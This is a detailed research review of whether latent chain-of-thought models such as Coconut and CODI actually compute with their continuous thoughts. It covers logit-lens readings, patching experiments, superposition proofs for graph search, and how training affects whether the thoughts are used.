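The first number in each cell below is the spread of the scores, from 0 (one candidate has the entire score) to 1 (the candidates split it evenly). The second is how often the leading candidate was correct. All of these models use GPT-2.

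| Latent positions used | Coconut | Pause positions | Shuffled curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 / 63.8% | 0.51 / 65.1% | 0.44 / 90.7% |
| 1 | 0.47 / 65.1% | 0.51 / 64.9% | 0.46 / 90.7% |
| 2 | 0.48 / 63.2% | 0.48 / 71.6% | 0.32 / 89.1% |
| 3 | 0.26 / 85.2% | 0.23 / 88.6% | 0.37 / 86.6% |
| 4 | 0.14 / 92.9% | 0.13 / 97.3% | 0.38 / 70.9% |

Coconut shows the expected pattern, a wide spread that narrows onto correct categories. The pause model shows it at least as clearly, so the pattern evidently doesn't need latent thoughts. The pause model could still be doing some kind of search inside its layers, since its later positions can attend to earlier ones.

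The shuffled curriculum kept the feedback and reversed the trend in accuracy, although only 30% of its training updates departed from the schedule. The reversal didn't appear on Llama, where the leading candidate was correct 85% to 91% of the time at every depth.

The raw probabilities suggest a simple reason for the reversal. With zero or one thought, Coconut and the pause model gave all the candidates together a probability that rounds to zero, while the shuffled-curriculum model gave them 95% and 97%. Coconut spends the end of its training answering after six thoughts, so it may have forgotten how to write out a solution after one. The shuffled model kept practising. If so, the rising curve mostly records how close the test is to the format the model last trained on, and the wide spread in the first two rows describes how Coconut divides up almost nothing. (In Hao and colleagues' own example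 the probabilities were substantial.)

It is also easy to score well in the accuracy column. With no training on the task and no latent thoughts, GPT-2 ranked a correct candidate first 81.3% of the time, perhaps because some categories appear more often in the question. Few ProsQA problems go deep enough for a long test. Only 182 of the 500 had two or more candidates at the fourth level, and only 26 did at the fifth.

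### Two numbers in six thoughts

The evidence that latent thoughts do real computation is stronger in arithmetic, where removing or swapping the thoughts often changes the answer. The first evidence was limited. Hao and colleagues decoded one thought from one word problem and found values useful for solving it, and the original CODI paper reported similar results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point to a more thorough experiment by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who studied a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B.

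The test used 20 templates for three-step problems, filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. The final 24 didn't appear, which makes sense because CODI's training text leaves out the last step. Linear probes, simple predictors trained on the model's internal states, also recovered information about the calculation.

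Both intermediate values were usually easy to read even when the model got the problem wrong, so a clear reading doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The patching results are what make this experiment convincing. Cywiński and colleagues replaced one latent vector with an average taken from other problems:

- If those problems had the same intermediate value, accuracy stayed the same.
- If they had different values, accuracy fell, but only at the third and fifth vectors.

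A vector for 8 from another problem therefore works about as well as the model's own. Replacing the fifth vector with one for a different number also made the model give the answer implied by that number much more often than a random replacement did. In the team problem, for example, changing 16 to 20 should give 8 + 20 = 28. But most of the time the model didn't give the implied answer, perhaps because the question still pointed to the original one.

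They therefore averaged the model's internal record of the question over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the structure of the problem but cut accuracy from about 55% to almost nothing. Restoring the latent vectors recovered roughly 20 percentage points. Averaged vectors with the right intermediate values recovered just as much, while vectors with the wrong values recovered nothing. The two stored intermediate values seem to account for most of what the vectors contributed in this test, but the model still needed the question for much of its accuracy.

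All the templates needed exactly two intermediate values, so the experiment can't show what happens on longer or less regular problems.

### When the chain gets longer

A controlled task gives a clearer view of longer chains. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer with CODI on repeated multiplication. The model gets a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. It starts with s₁ = x₁, then repeats one rule:

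sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5. The second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens found the intermediate value (5 in the example) in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last input (4) was missing from the thoughts, but a probe could read it at the marker just before the answer. The model apparently kept the intermediate result in its thoughts and combined it with the last input at the end.

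Liang and Pan then changed the second input so that the model got the wrong intermediate value, and patched in states from the original run. Patching the marker that starts latent reasoning fully restored the correct answer. Patching the first thought restored it in about 80% of cases, and patching the second in about 70%. Patching any of the later thoughts did not restore it, even though the value could be decoded there with the lens too. The later copies of the value may be redundant, since the model can still get the wrong value from the earlier thoughts.

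The start marker's success also suggests that the model had computed the intermediate value before it fed anything back. On these short problems, then, the latent loop mostly carries a result forward.

With three steps, both intermediate values appeared in the thoughts, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two did. The arithmetic of remainders helps explain how the model can do without the earlier values, because some steps make much of the early history irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Both 3 and 8 lead to 30, so after this step it no longer matters which of them the model had.

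With a prime modulus, such as 53 instead of 50, multiplying by any input except 0 keeps all the possible values distinct, so the early numbers still affect the answer. Liang and Pan found that with prime moduli, accuracy fell and the intermediate values largely disappeared from the thoughts. They saw the same change in a second task, where they could directly control how many steps merged different states. CODI can therefore learn a short calculation in vector form, but in this small model the calculation failed where a long, exact chain was most necessary.

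### Searching for whole solutions

Finding one intermediate value is easier than finding a complete solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions in Coconut and CODI models on GSM8K-Aug by working backwards through the ten top-ranked tokens at each latent position. For the employee problem, the search starts with 360 and checks earlier positions for 240 and 600, the numbers that produce it. It then checks for 180 and 60, and so on. It ignores symbols such as plus and minus, which the models rarely encode in a readable form. Each problem had between one and ten accepted solutions, with a median of five.

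When the search could take numbers directly from the question, it found a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. When every number had to appear in the thoughts, the rates fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others.

A model can read 600 from the question and doesn't need to store it, so the lower rates are only weak evidence against the models. But they show that the search sometimes needs to find very little. On a two-step problem, one intermediate result and the answer can be enough. With GPT-2, Coconut's rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, and CODI's fell from 85% to 20%.

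The method causes some of the misses. The lens reads single tokens, so a thought may hold 30% as "30" while the accepted solution has 30/100. In another case, the model seems to have added three numbers at once, skipping a subtotal that the search required.

As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found even the best of five random solutions only 2% to 8% of the time. The comparison is probably too easy, because a solution to another problem contains mostly unrelated numbers. Wrong calculations with the numbers in the same question would be a harder test.

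When the model's answer was wrong, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. The readings can also help explain an error. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. GPT-2 Coconut's thoughts decoded to 40 and then 140, and it answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

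### Checking a decoded step

An overseer won't usually have the correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, in which they guess the steps from the thoughts and check each guess by editing the question.

In their example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find how many were given out. One of the thoughts in a CODI model decodes to 17. The program finds two calculations that could give 17 from the available numbers: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. It then changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks the same thought.

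| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three readings. The same process gives 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completes the solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to 460 test problems, all with single-token numbers that didn't repeat, and made three checks on each step. They could verify a full chain of steps for 93% of GPT-2 Coconut's correct answers when each step had to pass one check, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the program keeps trying candidates until one passes, and the wrong calculation in the medals example passes one check.

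Verified chains were less common for wrong answers, by as much as 62 points on GPT-2 Coconut. A missing chain could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable. The method worked much worse for Coconut on Llama, where the rate was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

These checks are better than a simple reading because the number in the thought has to change in the predicted way. But they edit the question rather than the thought, so they show that the thought tracks a calculation, not that the model uses the thought to get its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe state this limitation for both of their methods.

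### Why these readings point to ordinary calculation

The numbers decoded in these experiments are those a written solution would contain. CODI on Llama, for example, holds 8 and then 16. For superposition, the latent thoughts would have to hold alternatives, such as subtracting Bailey's $40 in one branch and adding it in another.

Finding two numbers in one vector wouldn't be enough to show that the model is following more than one solution, because both numbers can belong to the same solution, as 180 and 60 do in the employee problem. Aswal and colleagues found two or more different intermediate results at 10.7% of positions for Coconut and 12.6% for CODI on GPT-2, and these results also came from a single worked solution.

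The closest thing to competing alternatives appears at the answer. When the models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a problem wrong, the correct answer was still among the ten most likely tokens about half the time. For Bailey's problem, 60 ranked below 140 on that list. But any language model ranks other tokens below its top prediction, and these readings don't show that the model developed both answers in parallel.

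### Numbers in the control models

As with the search pattern on ProsQA, we need to ask whether the arithmetic readings depend on latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues counted how often the logit lens decoded any correct intermediate value at a latent position. They included two models never trained with latent positions, one with no training on the task and one that writes out its reasoning.

| Model | GPT-2: values found (%) | GPT-2: accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B: values found (%) | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy (%) |
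|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 0.4 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 28.2 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Pause positions | 62.1 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Shuffled curriculum | 42.1 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 51.7 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 |

The pause model matches intermediate values more often than CODI on both base models, but solves far fewer problems. On Llama, CODI does no better on this measure than a model with no training on the task. So a high match rate doesn't require feedback, and it is weak evidence of how well a model solves problems.

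However, the averages slightly understate CODI's result. On GPT-2, its match rate alternates between 70–75% at one position and about 0.5% at the next. The pause model stays near 60% at every position, and it gets credit each time even if it repeats the same number. At the positions where CODI holds numbers, it beats the pause model by 9 to 12 percentage points.

The alternation, which earlier work took as a sign that the model stores numbers in one thought and calculates in the next, isn't unique to CODI either. GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning shows a similar alternation when given latent positions, with matches of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four. On Llama, CODI loses the regular alternation.

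Aswal and colleagues also argue against an ordered calculation, because the match between each thought and the step with the same number gets worse with depth. That measure is too strict. In Cywiński and colleagues' model, the third vector held the first result and the fifth held the second, so the model would fail the measure even though its results are in order. Most problems also have too few steps to fill the later positions.

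A number decoded at a pause position may still be a real intermediate result, because the model can compute there. The pause control undermines only the claim that finding such numbers shows the model is using feedback.

### Which findings hold up

Llama Coconut shows why it is risky to rely on the lens alone. It had the most readable thoughts in Aswal and colleagues' comparison, at 72.5%. But its arithmetic accuracy fell by only 5.8 points when Dilgren and Wiegreffe, using their own copy of the model, replaced each thought with the average thought for that position. The same replacement lowered accuracy by 26.0 points for GPT-2 Coconut, 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI on Llama. An average thought resembles those the model normally processes but contains no information about the particular problem, so the larger losses are good evidence that those three models use problem-specific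 information. On ProsQA, the replacement never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

The evidence for calculation is strongest for CODI on short arithmetic problems. Cywiński and colleagues replaced one stored value with another, and the answer changed to match the new value more often than chance would explain. Liang and Pan restored correct answers by patching early states. The pause control doesn't weaken either result, because neither depends on how often a number is readable. The earlier finding that copied cache values can redirect a GPT-2 CODI model also supports these results, though other models trained the same way responded much less.

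GPT-2 Coconut's solutions are the easiest to decode and verify, and the model clearly depends on problem-specific information in its thoughts. It probably uses the numbers that the lens finds, but none of these experiments replaced one of those numbers with another and checked whether the model gave the predicted answer. A test like Cywiński and colleagues' could confirm that it uses them.

The breadth-first-search interpretation has no such support in fine-tuned models. The pause model shows the same pattern, and replacing the thoughts that supposedly hold the search with their average doesn't affect the answers.

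### Attention to the thoughts

Attention patterns are even weaker evidence. Aswal and colleagues measured how much attention the marker before the answer gave to the latent positions, averaged over all layers and heads (the separate attention units within a layer). On ProsQA with GPT-2, Coconut and CODI gave little attention to the latent positions, which fits the removal tests. But GPT-2 with no training on the task gave a good deal of attention to latent positions that it had never learned to use. On arithmetic, every model gave the latent positions a good deal of attention.

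Blocking attention is more informative than measuring it. In the two-step multiplication task, Liang and Pan stopped the answer marker from attending to the thoughts and to the markers on either side of them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to just one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy, but letting it attend to either marker alone did not.

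## When several candidate paths are held at once

The search patterns in fine-tuned Coconut models are weak evidence of parallel search, because a model without feedback shows them too. Parallel search may still be possible. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a very small transformer can do it with latent thoughts, and some small models trained from scratch seem to do something similar. (This is a different Zhu from the lead author of the survey on latent reasoning.)

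### A transformer that follows every link

The proof uses an abstract version of ProsQA. The model gets a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which is reachable from the start.

A graph has five nodes and the links A → B, A → C, B → D and E → C. The task is to decide whether D or E can be reached from A. The answer is D, through B. C is a dead end, and no link leads to E.

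Zhu and colleagues give each node a vector u of length one, at right angles to the vectors of all the other nodes. They show that with suitable weights, the latent thought after c steps is

t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most c steps, and |V_c| is the size of that set. In the example:

- start: u_A
- first thought: (u_A + u_B + u_C) / √3
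- second thought: (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D) / 2

Two layers are enough to compute the next thought from the current one. A marker follows each link in the list, and the first layer copies both ends of the link into that marker. The marker for B → D then stores B as the source and D as the target.

In the second layer, the model takes the dot product of the current thought with the source stored in each marker. For the first thought, this is 1/√3, or about 0.58, when the source is A or B, and 0 when it is E. The model therefore attends to A → B, A → C and B → D and adds their targets to the thought, which brings in D.

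The weights in the sum are still uneven, because the thought already contained B and C, and attention also adds small amounts from links that don't match. A small network after the attention layer sets every weight above a threshold to one and the rest to zero. Rescaling the result to length one gives the second thought. At the answer marker, the model compares the last thought with the two options. D has a weight of 1/2 and E has none, so the model answers D.

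A model that writes out its reasoning would have to pick B or C at the first step. If it picked C, it would have to detect the dead end and go back.

The number of latent thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected nodes. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, the best known result needs on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with a diameter of 10, that means at most ten latent thoughts, compared with about a million written steps. But Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer written steps would be enough, and they leave a proof of the minimum to future work.

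The construction needs wide vectors to achieve its speed. Each node name needs its own direction, so the vectors must have more dimensions than there are names. GPT-2 has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its embeddings can't all be perpendicular to one another. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular vectors could need fewer dimensions. The construction is also hard to apply to GPT-2 on ProsQA, because a made-up name can take several tokens and so has no single embedding to put in the mixture.

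The thoughts in this construction also contain only nodes, without the paths that lead to them. For example, the second thought includes D but doesn't record that the route to D went through B. This is enough to choose between D and E, but it is less than holding several complete lines of reasoning.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that any particular Coconut or CODI model has them.

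### How training could find such weights

*Emergence of Superposition*, by the same six researchers, studies training by analysing a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it contains. If μ is zero, the model treats all links alike and can't search. If μ is very large, the nodes with the most incoming links crowd out the others.

Suppose two explored nodes link to X, only one links to Y, and each explored node has weight λ in the current thought. The model's probability for X is then e^(μλ) times its probability for Y. This ratio is 2.7 when μλ is 1 and 148 when μλ is 5.

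The training data contain one correct path per problem, and the loss rewards the model for predicting the next node on that path. Under this loss, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of explored nodes that link to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of the same count over the model's current predictions, and it rises with μ as the predictions shift towards heavily linked nodes. If the correct node isn't the most heavily linked one, the two terms balance at some finite μ, and μ stops growing. Several candidates then keep comparable weights because local information doesn't reveal which branch is right, even though the model was trained on only one path per problem.

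μ keeps growing if the correct node has the most incoming links. It also keeps growing if the loss accepts any reachable node, because the loss then doesn't penalize the model for favoring the one with the most incoming links.

This analysis assumes that the first layer already copies the links correctly and that the earlier thoughts are already even mixtures, and it leaves the softmax out of the attention. As a check, the researchers trained a complete two-layer transformer, which reached 96.2% accuracy. Its preference for links from the newest nodes grew and then leveled off after about 125 passes through the data, much as the theory predicts.

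This training still supplied a correct node for every step. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, argue that a target at each step is essential. They studied transformers that use one layer per step, with an even mixture of the reachable nodes as the ideal state. For three steps, their theory predicted a final cosine similarity to the ideal of 0.35 if the loss covered only the last state, and 0.71 if it covered every state. They measured 0.37 and 0.69. When only the last state has a target, the learning signal weakens with each layer it travels back through, and it weakens faster in graphs with more branches. (They also cite n² as a proven minimum for written reasoning, which it isn't.)

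Their analysis keeps the number of steps fixed during training. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead started with easy problems and added a latent thought each time the problems got harder. Their models learned graph reachability from final answers alone and did at least as well as latent models trained with intermediate steps. So a model can sometimes learn useful thoughts without a target for each one.

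Useful thoughts needn't contain several candidates, though. In Gatmiry and colleagues' main theoretical example, parity, the model has to multiply a list of +1s and −1s, so each thought needs to carry only a single value, the product so far. A model could depend completely on such thoughts without any superposition.

### Small models trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues looked for their mechanism in a two-layer transformer trained from scratch. They used ProsQA problems with three or four steps and gave each node its own token. After i latent thoughts, the model had to output the i-th node on the correct path. Unlike the original Coconut curriculum, this curriculum never trains the model to write a whole solution.

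The model solved nearly all the test problems. Two-layer models that wrote out their steps or answered directly solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%.

The attention in the second layer broadly matched the construction. At the first step, links from reachable nodes received an average score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for links from unreachable nodes. Attention then shifted increasingly toward the correct path, though the model still followed other branches. By the fourth step, links on the correct path scored 2.23, while links from the newest nodes averaged 0.61 and links from unreachable nodes 0.12.

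Training on the correct path could explain that preference, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a version whose target was a random node at the right distance from the start. This version was also nearly perfect and its thoughts had a similar pattern, so the model evidently didn't need training on the correct path to learn to search.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer model and also tested it with its latent thoughts removed. The model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without them. In its readouts, the correct next node usually had the largest share, but its wrong neighbors also had a substantial share. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, by contrast, the final answer ranked first in the readouts from the start. The small model still showed the mixed pattern when they first trained it on written solutions, so training to predict one token at a time isn't enough to eliminate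 it.

This is good evidence for superposition in a trained model, but the 81-point drop overstates how much the thoughts contribute. A score of 13.8% is far below chance, so the model usually named neither option, probably because it had never learned to answer without thoughts. The direct-answer model's 75% is a better baseline, and the gain over it is about 20 points. Part of that gain may come from training on the intermediate nodes. Training a model on the same curriculum but with fixed pause vectors would show how much.

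The readouts also need careful interpretation, because divided probability alone doesn't establish superposition. The model is trained to name a node before it can tell which branch is correct, so a good model should divide its probability between the branches. A written-reasoning model would do the same just before choosing a token. In superposition, the next thought must also extend each branch. Zhu and colleagues' attention scores suggest that it does. A more direct test on the five-node graph would be to subtract B from the first thought and check whether D disappears from the second.

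### Depth, width or poor training

The small models differ from the fine-tuned GPT-2 in both depth and pretraining, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained deeper models from scratch. The table shows their original results, followed by averages over three training runs from a later version of the paper.

| Layers | With thoughts (%) | Without (%) | Three-run average with (%) | Three-run average without (%) |
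|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 54.4 |

Their explanation was model capacity. A two-layer model can't trace a long path in one pass, so it has to use its latent thoughts. A 12-layer model is deep enough to work out the answer while it processes the question, and training may lead it to do that instead. This would also explain why the fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers, can solve ProsQA without its latent thoughts.

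But a successful shortcut should produce correct answers. The fine-tuned GPT-2 scored above 96% with or without its thoughts, whereas the 12-layer model trained from scratch scored only 61.6% with its thoughts, worse than the two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained to answer directly. The readouts don't look like a shortcut either, because at eight and 12 layers most of the probability went to nodes that were neither the answer nor a possible next step.

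A simpler explanation is that the deeper models were badly trained. Deep networks are often harder to train from scratch, and settings that suit two layers may not suit 12. At 12 layers, the gap between scores with and without thoughts averaged 17.3 points, with a standard deviation of 26.8 across runs, so some runs may have depended heavily on their thoughts.

The revised main table supports this explanation. The eight-layer model scores 95.2% with thoughts and 53.0% without, and the 12-layer model scores 91.2% and 34.1%. Both solve the task and still need their thoughts, so depth alone doesn't force a model to use a shortcut. The three-run averages in the appendix are less favorable, and the text there still describes a shortcut pattern that depends on depth.

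The revision puts more weight on the width of the vectors. These are the results for two-layer models:

| Numbers per vector | With thoughts (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 |

The theoretical estimate is that graphs of this size need roughly 28 dimensions, but models with 32 or even 128 dimensions barely used their thoughts. The same objection applies here, because the narrow models also failed to learn the task. Width may matter because a mixture needs enough dimensions to hold its candidates, or because wider networks are easier to train. In both sets of experiments, the models that solved the task best also had the largest drop in performance when their thoughts were removed.

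### A hundred continuations from the same thoughts

Cui and colleagues looked for multiple candidates in a fine-tuned model by sampling from it repeatedly. They used GPT-2 with Coconut on GSM8K, where the model does depend on its latent thoughts. They kept training the model on the earlier stages so that it could still write out the remaining steps after a few latent thoughts.

For each problem, the model produced one to five latent thoughts, then generated 100 sampled written continuations from that point. For comparison, it did the same after one to five written steps. The table shows the average number of distinct next steps and final answers among each set of 100 continuations.

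| Steps before sampling | Next steps, latent | Next steps, written | Final answers, latent | Final answers, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 | 28.35 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 | 25.50 | 6.59 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 | 21.82 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 | 17.74 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 | 15.84 | 1.37 |

Latent thoughts left far more possibilities open than written steps did, but part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. The model chose the initial written steps deterministically, so all 100 written continuations started from the same partial solution. After five written steps, most problems are finished and the model only has to copy the result. A fairer comparison would also sample the initial written steps, so that continuations could start from different partial solutions.

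Cui and colleagues argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating candidates. Since the number of candidates eventually falls, they conclude that the model prunes some paths. That is possible, but the fall alone doesn't rule out parallel search, because different calculations can lead to the same answer and a useful search should narrow as it approaches one. The written continuations also became less varied with depth, and by a much larger proportion.

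With the extra variety, at least one of the 100 continuations was correct on 82.34% of problems after one latent thought, compared with 62.17% after one written step. But the most common of the 100 answers was correct about equally often, on 44.20% of problems after the latent thought and 44.12% after the written step. After five steps, the most common answer was correct less often with latent thoughts (39.42%) than with written steps (43.59%).

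These two measures can differ so much because, in 100 attempts, a model has many chances to reach the correct answer by luck. If each attempt has a 3% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, but a majority vote would almost never choose the correct answer.

Varied answers don't require parallel search, either. In the employee problem, a latent thought might hold a single, imprecise version of 240, the number of people who got a promotion or a bonus. Sampling could then give 360, 350 or 420 even if the model never worked through three solutions. Adding noise to an ordinary step-by-step calculation would also increase the number of distinct answers.

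*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on extra valid solutions to each problem. The extra solutions might have helped if a thought could hold several at once.

Cui and colleagues also compared methods by running all the reasoning in latent thoughts and sampling only the answer. They suggest that stronger supervision of the thoughts reduces variety. CoLaR's result on GPT-2 is consistent with this, with an average of 3.21 distinct answers against 15.84 for the modified Coconut. But SIM-CoT supervises each thought more closely than CODI and still gave slightly more distinct answers on both base models. Methods with more varied answers also weren't reliably better at finding the correct one. On Llama, CODI gave fewer distinct answers than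 the modified Coconut (6.39 against 10.0) but found the correct answer at least once on 73.84% of problems, compared with 59.00%.

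## How training decides whether latent thoughts are used

Coconut can produce one model that ignores its latent thoughts on ProsQA and another that needs them on arithmetic. The training loss helps explain the difference. In the final stage it is

loss = −log p(answer | question, thoughts)

The model can attend to both the question and the thoughts when it answers. If it has learned to give the right answer with a probability of 0.99 from the question alone, the loss is only about 0.01, and using the thoughts could hardly lower it. If the answer doesn't depend on the thoughts, small changes to them don't change the loss, so the gradient with respect to them is zero and training stops improving them.

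Adding a second loss term to shape the thoughts may not make the model use them. Wei and colleagues point out in their CALR work that the thoughts can encode a written solution while the model learns to answer from the question. Both losses are then low, even though the model never uses the solution in its thoughts.

GPT-2 solves about 76% of ProsQA problems when trained only on direct answers, but fewer than 20% of arithmetic problems, so latent thoughts could help it much more on arithmetic. However, a hard task isn't always enough to make a model use them. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained two versions of GPT-2 with latent thoughts on GSM8K-Aug, using a loss on the final answer only. These versions scored 9.8% and 18.3%, compared with 18.7% for a model with no thoughts and 43.1% for one that wrote out its steps.

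The first thought received most of the gradient, and the later ones received very little. Without written steps in the training text, adding the thoughts gradually didn't help either, and accuracy peaked at 18.7%. Gatmiry and colleagues did get useful thoughts by training on final answers alone, but they used gradually harder problems.

### Following one model through training

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested copies of models saved throughout training to see when they stop following the reasoning that a ProsQA problem requires. Their test changes one sentence in the question so that the other option becomes correct. In the problem about Tom, the path runs from terpus through brimpus to lempus. Changing "every brimpus is a lempus" to "every brimpus is a scrompus" makes the other option, scrompus, the right answer.

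A search program confirmed that each edit cut off the old answer and made the new one reachable. This worked for 405 of the 500 test problems. The other 95 had extra paths, so no single change would do. Jin and colleagues then define

counterfactual responsiveness = (problems right both before and after the edit) / (problems right before the edit)

The edit is to the question, and the model produces its own thoughts for each version. The measure therefore shows whether the answer follows the links in the problem, by whatever route. These are the results for Coconut on GPT-2, with the responsiveness worked out from the published counts:

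| Passes through the data | Latent thoughts | Right before the edit (%) | Counterfactual responsiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8 | 78.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7 | 37.8 |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6 | 28.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8 | 19.9 |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5 | 16.6 |

After 48 passes, the model got 391 of the 405 original problems right. After the edit, it switched to the new answer on 65 of those 391 and kept the old one on the other 326. Accuracy on the original problems had risen by more than 40 points since the fifth pass, and no one could have detected the change from that accuracy curve.

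Responsiveness fell most when the model moved from two thoughts to three. Jin and colleagues repeated the training from two more random starting points, up to the 25th pass, and the drops at this transition across the three runs were 31, 45 and 39 points. Average responsiveness was 65–68% in the stage with two thoughts, 26–31% with three and 13–15% with four, while accuracy rose from about 77% to 88% and then 93%. When they kept a model at two thoughts for six extra passes, responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell to 44% as soon as they added the third thought. So the change in the curriculum, rather than longer training alone, seems to cause the drop.

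The drop in responsiveness is more simply explained by the model no longer writing out steps than by it abandoning thoughts it had once used. Coconut removes written steps starting with the first, and 335 of the 405 edits change the last link on the path. Until all of a problem's steps are latent, the model still writes out that link and can copy it from the edited question. Responsiveness for problems of each length fell at the stage where their steps became fully latent, or one stage earlier. Replacing all the thoughts with noise of matched length changed only 13.9% of answers after six passes, 3.8% after 20 and none after 48, so most answers never depended much on what the thoughts contained.

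Jin and colleagues also ran the twin test, which was missing from the ProsQA experiments. At three points in training, they moved latent thoughts between the original and edited versions of each problem, in both directions. Only two of 2,430 answers changed. In more than 800 of those transfers, the model had given opposite answers to the two versions, so many more answers should have changed if the latent thoughts determined which one it gave.

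### What the shortcut probably is

Removal tests don't show whether a model that solves ProsQA in one pass traces the links correctly or relies on a surface cue. The edits also help answer this question, because a model that traced the links should follow the edit. The GPT-2 model trained only on direct answers got 80.2% of the original problems right, but its responsiveness was 0.3%.

Coconut's errors support the same conclusion. On 345 of the problems, Jin and colleagues also made an edit that left the answer unchanged. After 48 passes, Coconut got 96.8% of these right, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the model wasn't merely confused by the new sentence; something in the edited question still led it to the old answer. It may have been the group of categories around each option, because changing one link leaves most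 of lempus's other connections in Tom's part of the graph.

This isn't quite proof, because a model can ignore the edit and still be right when the answer hasn't changed. A model that traces links correctly on typical graphs might also fail on the edited ones, since some may be unusual even though the ProsQA generator could have produced them all.

Written reasoning looks much better on this test. Its accuracy on the original problems was only 75.6%, but its responsiveness was 72.5%, so it got both versions right on 54.8% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for Coconut. Coconut had the higher score on ProsQA but was much worse at the task that the score is supposed to measure.

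CODI never had an early responsive phase. Its responsiveness was zero after the first pass, below 1% through the 18th, and 3.8% at its best checkpoint. It uses six latent thoughts from the start, so it has no stage in which it writes the last link after a few thoughts. The methods differed in the same way on Llama-3.2-1B, where Coconut's responsiveness fell by 42 points over the stages with two and three thoughts. But the repeat runs cover only Coconut on GPT-2, and the two methods used different training settings.

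### The same arithmetic with two answer options

ProsQA and GSM8K differ in many ways besides difficulty. To narrow the comparison, Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same arithmetic problems. The model had to produce the number in one version, and in the other it chose between the correct number and a wrong one, such as an intermediate result or double the right answer. Each cell gives the share of answers that changed at the first checkpoint tested, then at the last.

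| Replacement for the latent thoughts | Model produces the number (%) | Model chooses between two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of matched length | 64.1 → 87.4 | 31.6 → 10.1 |
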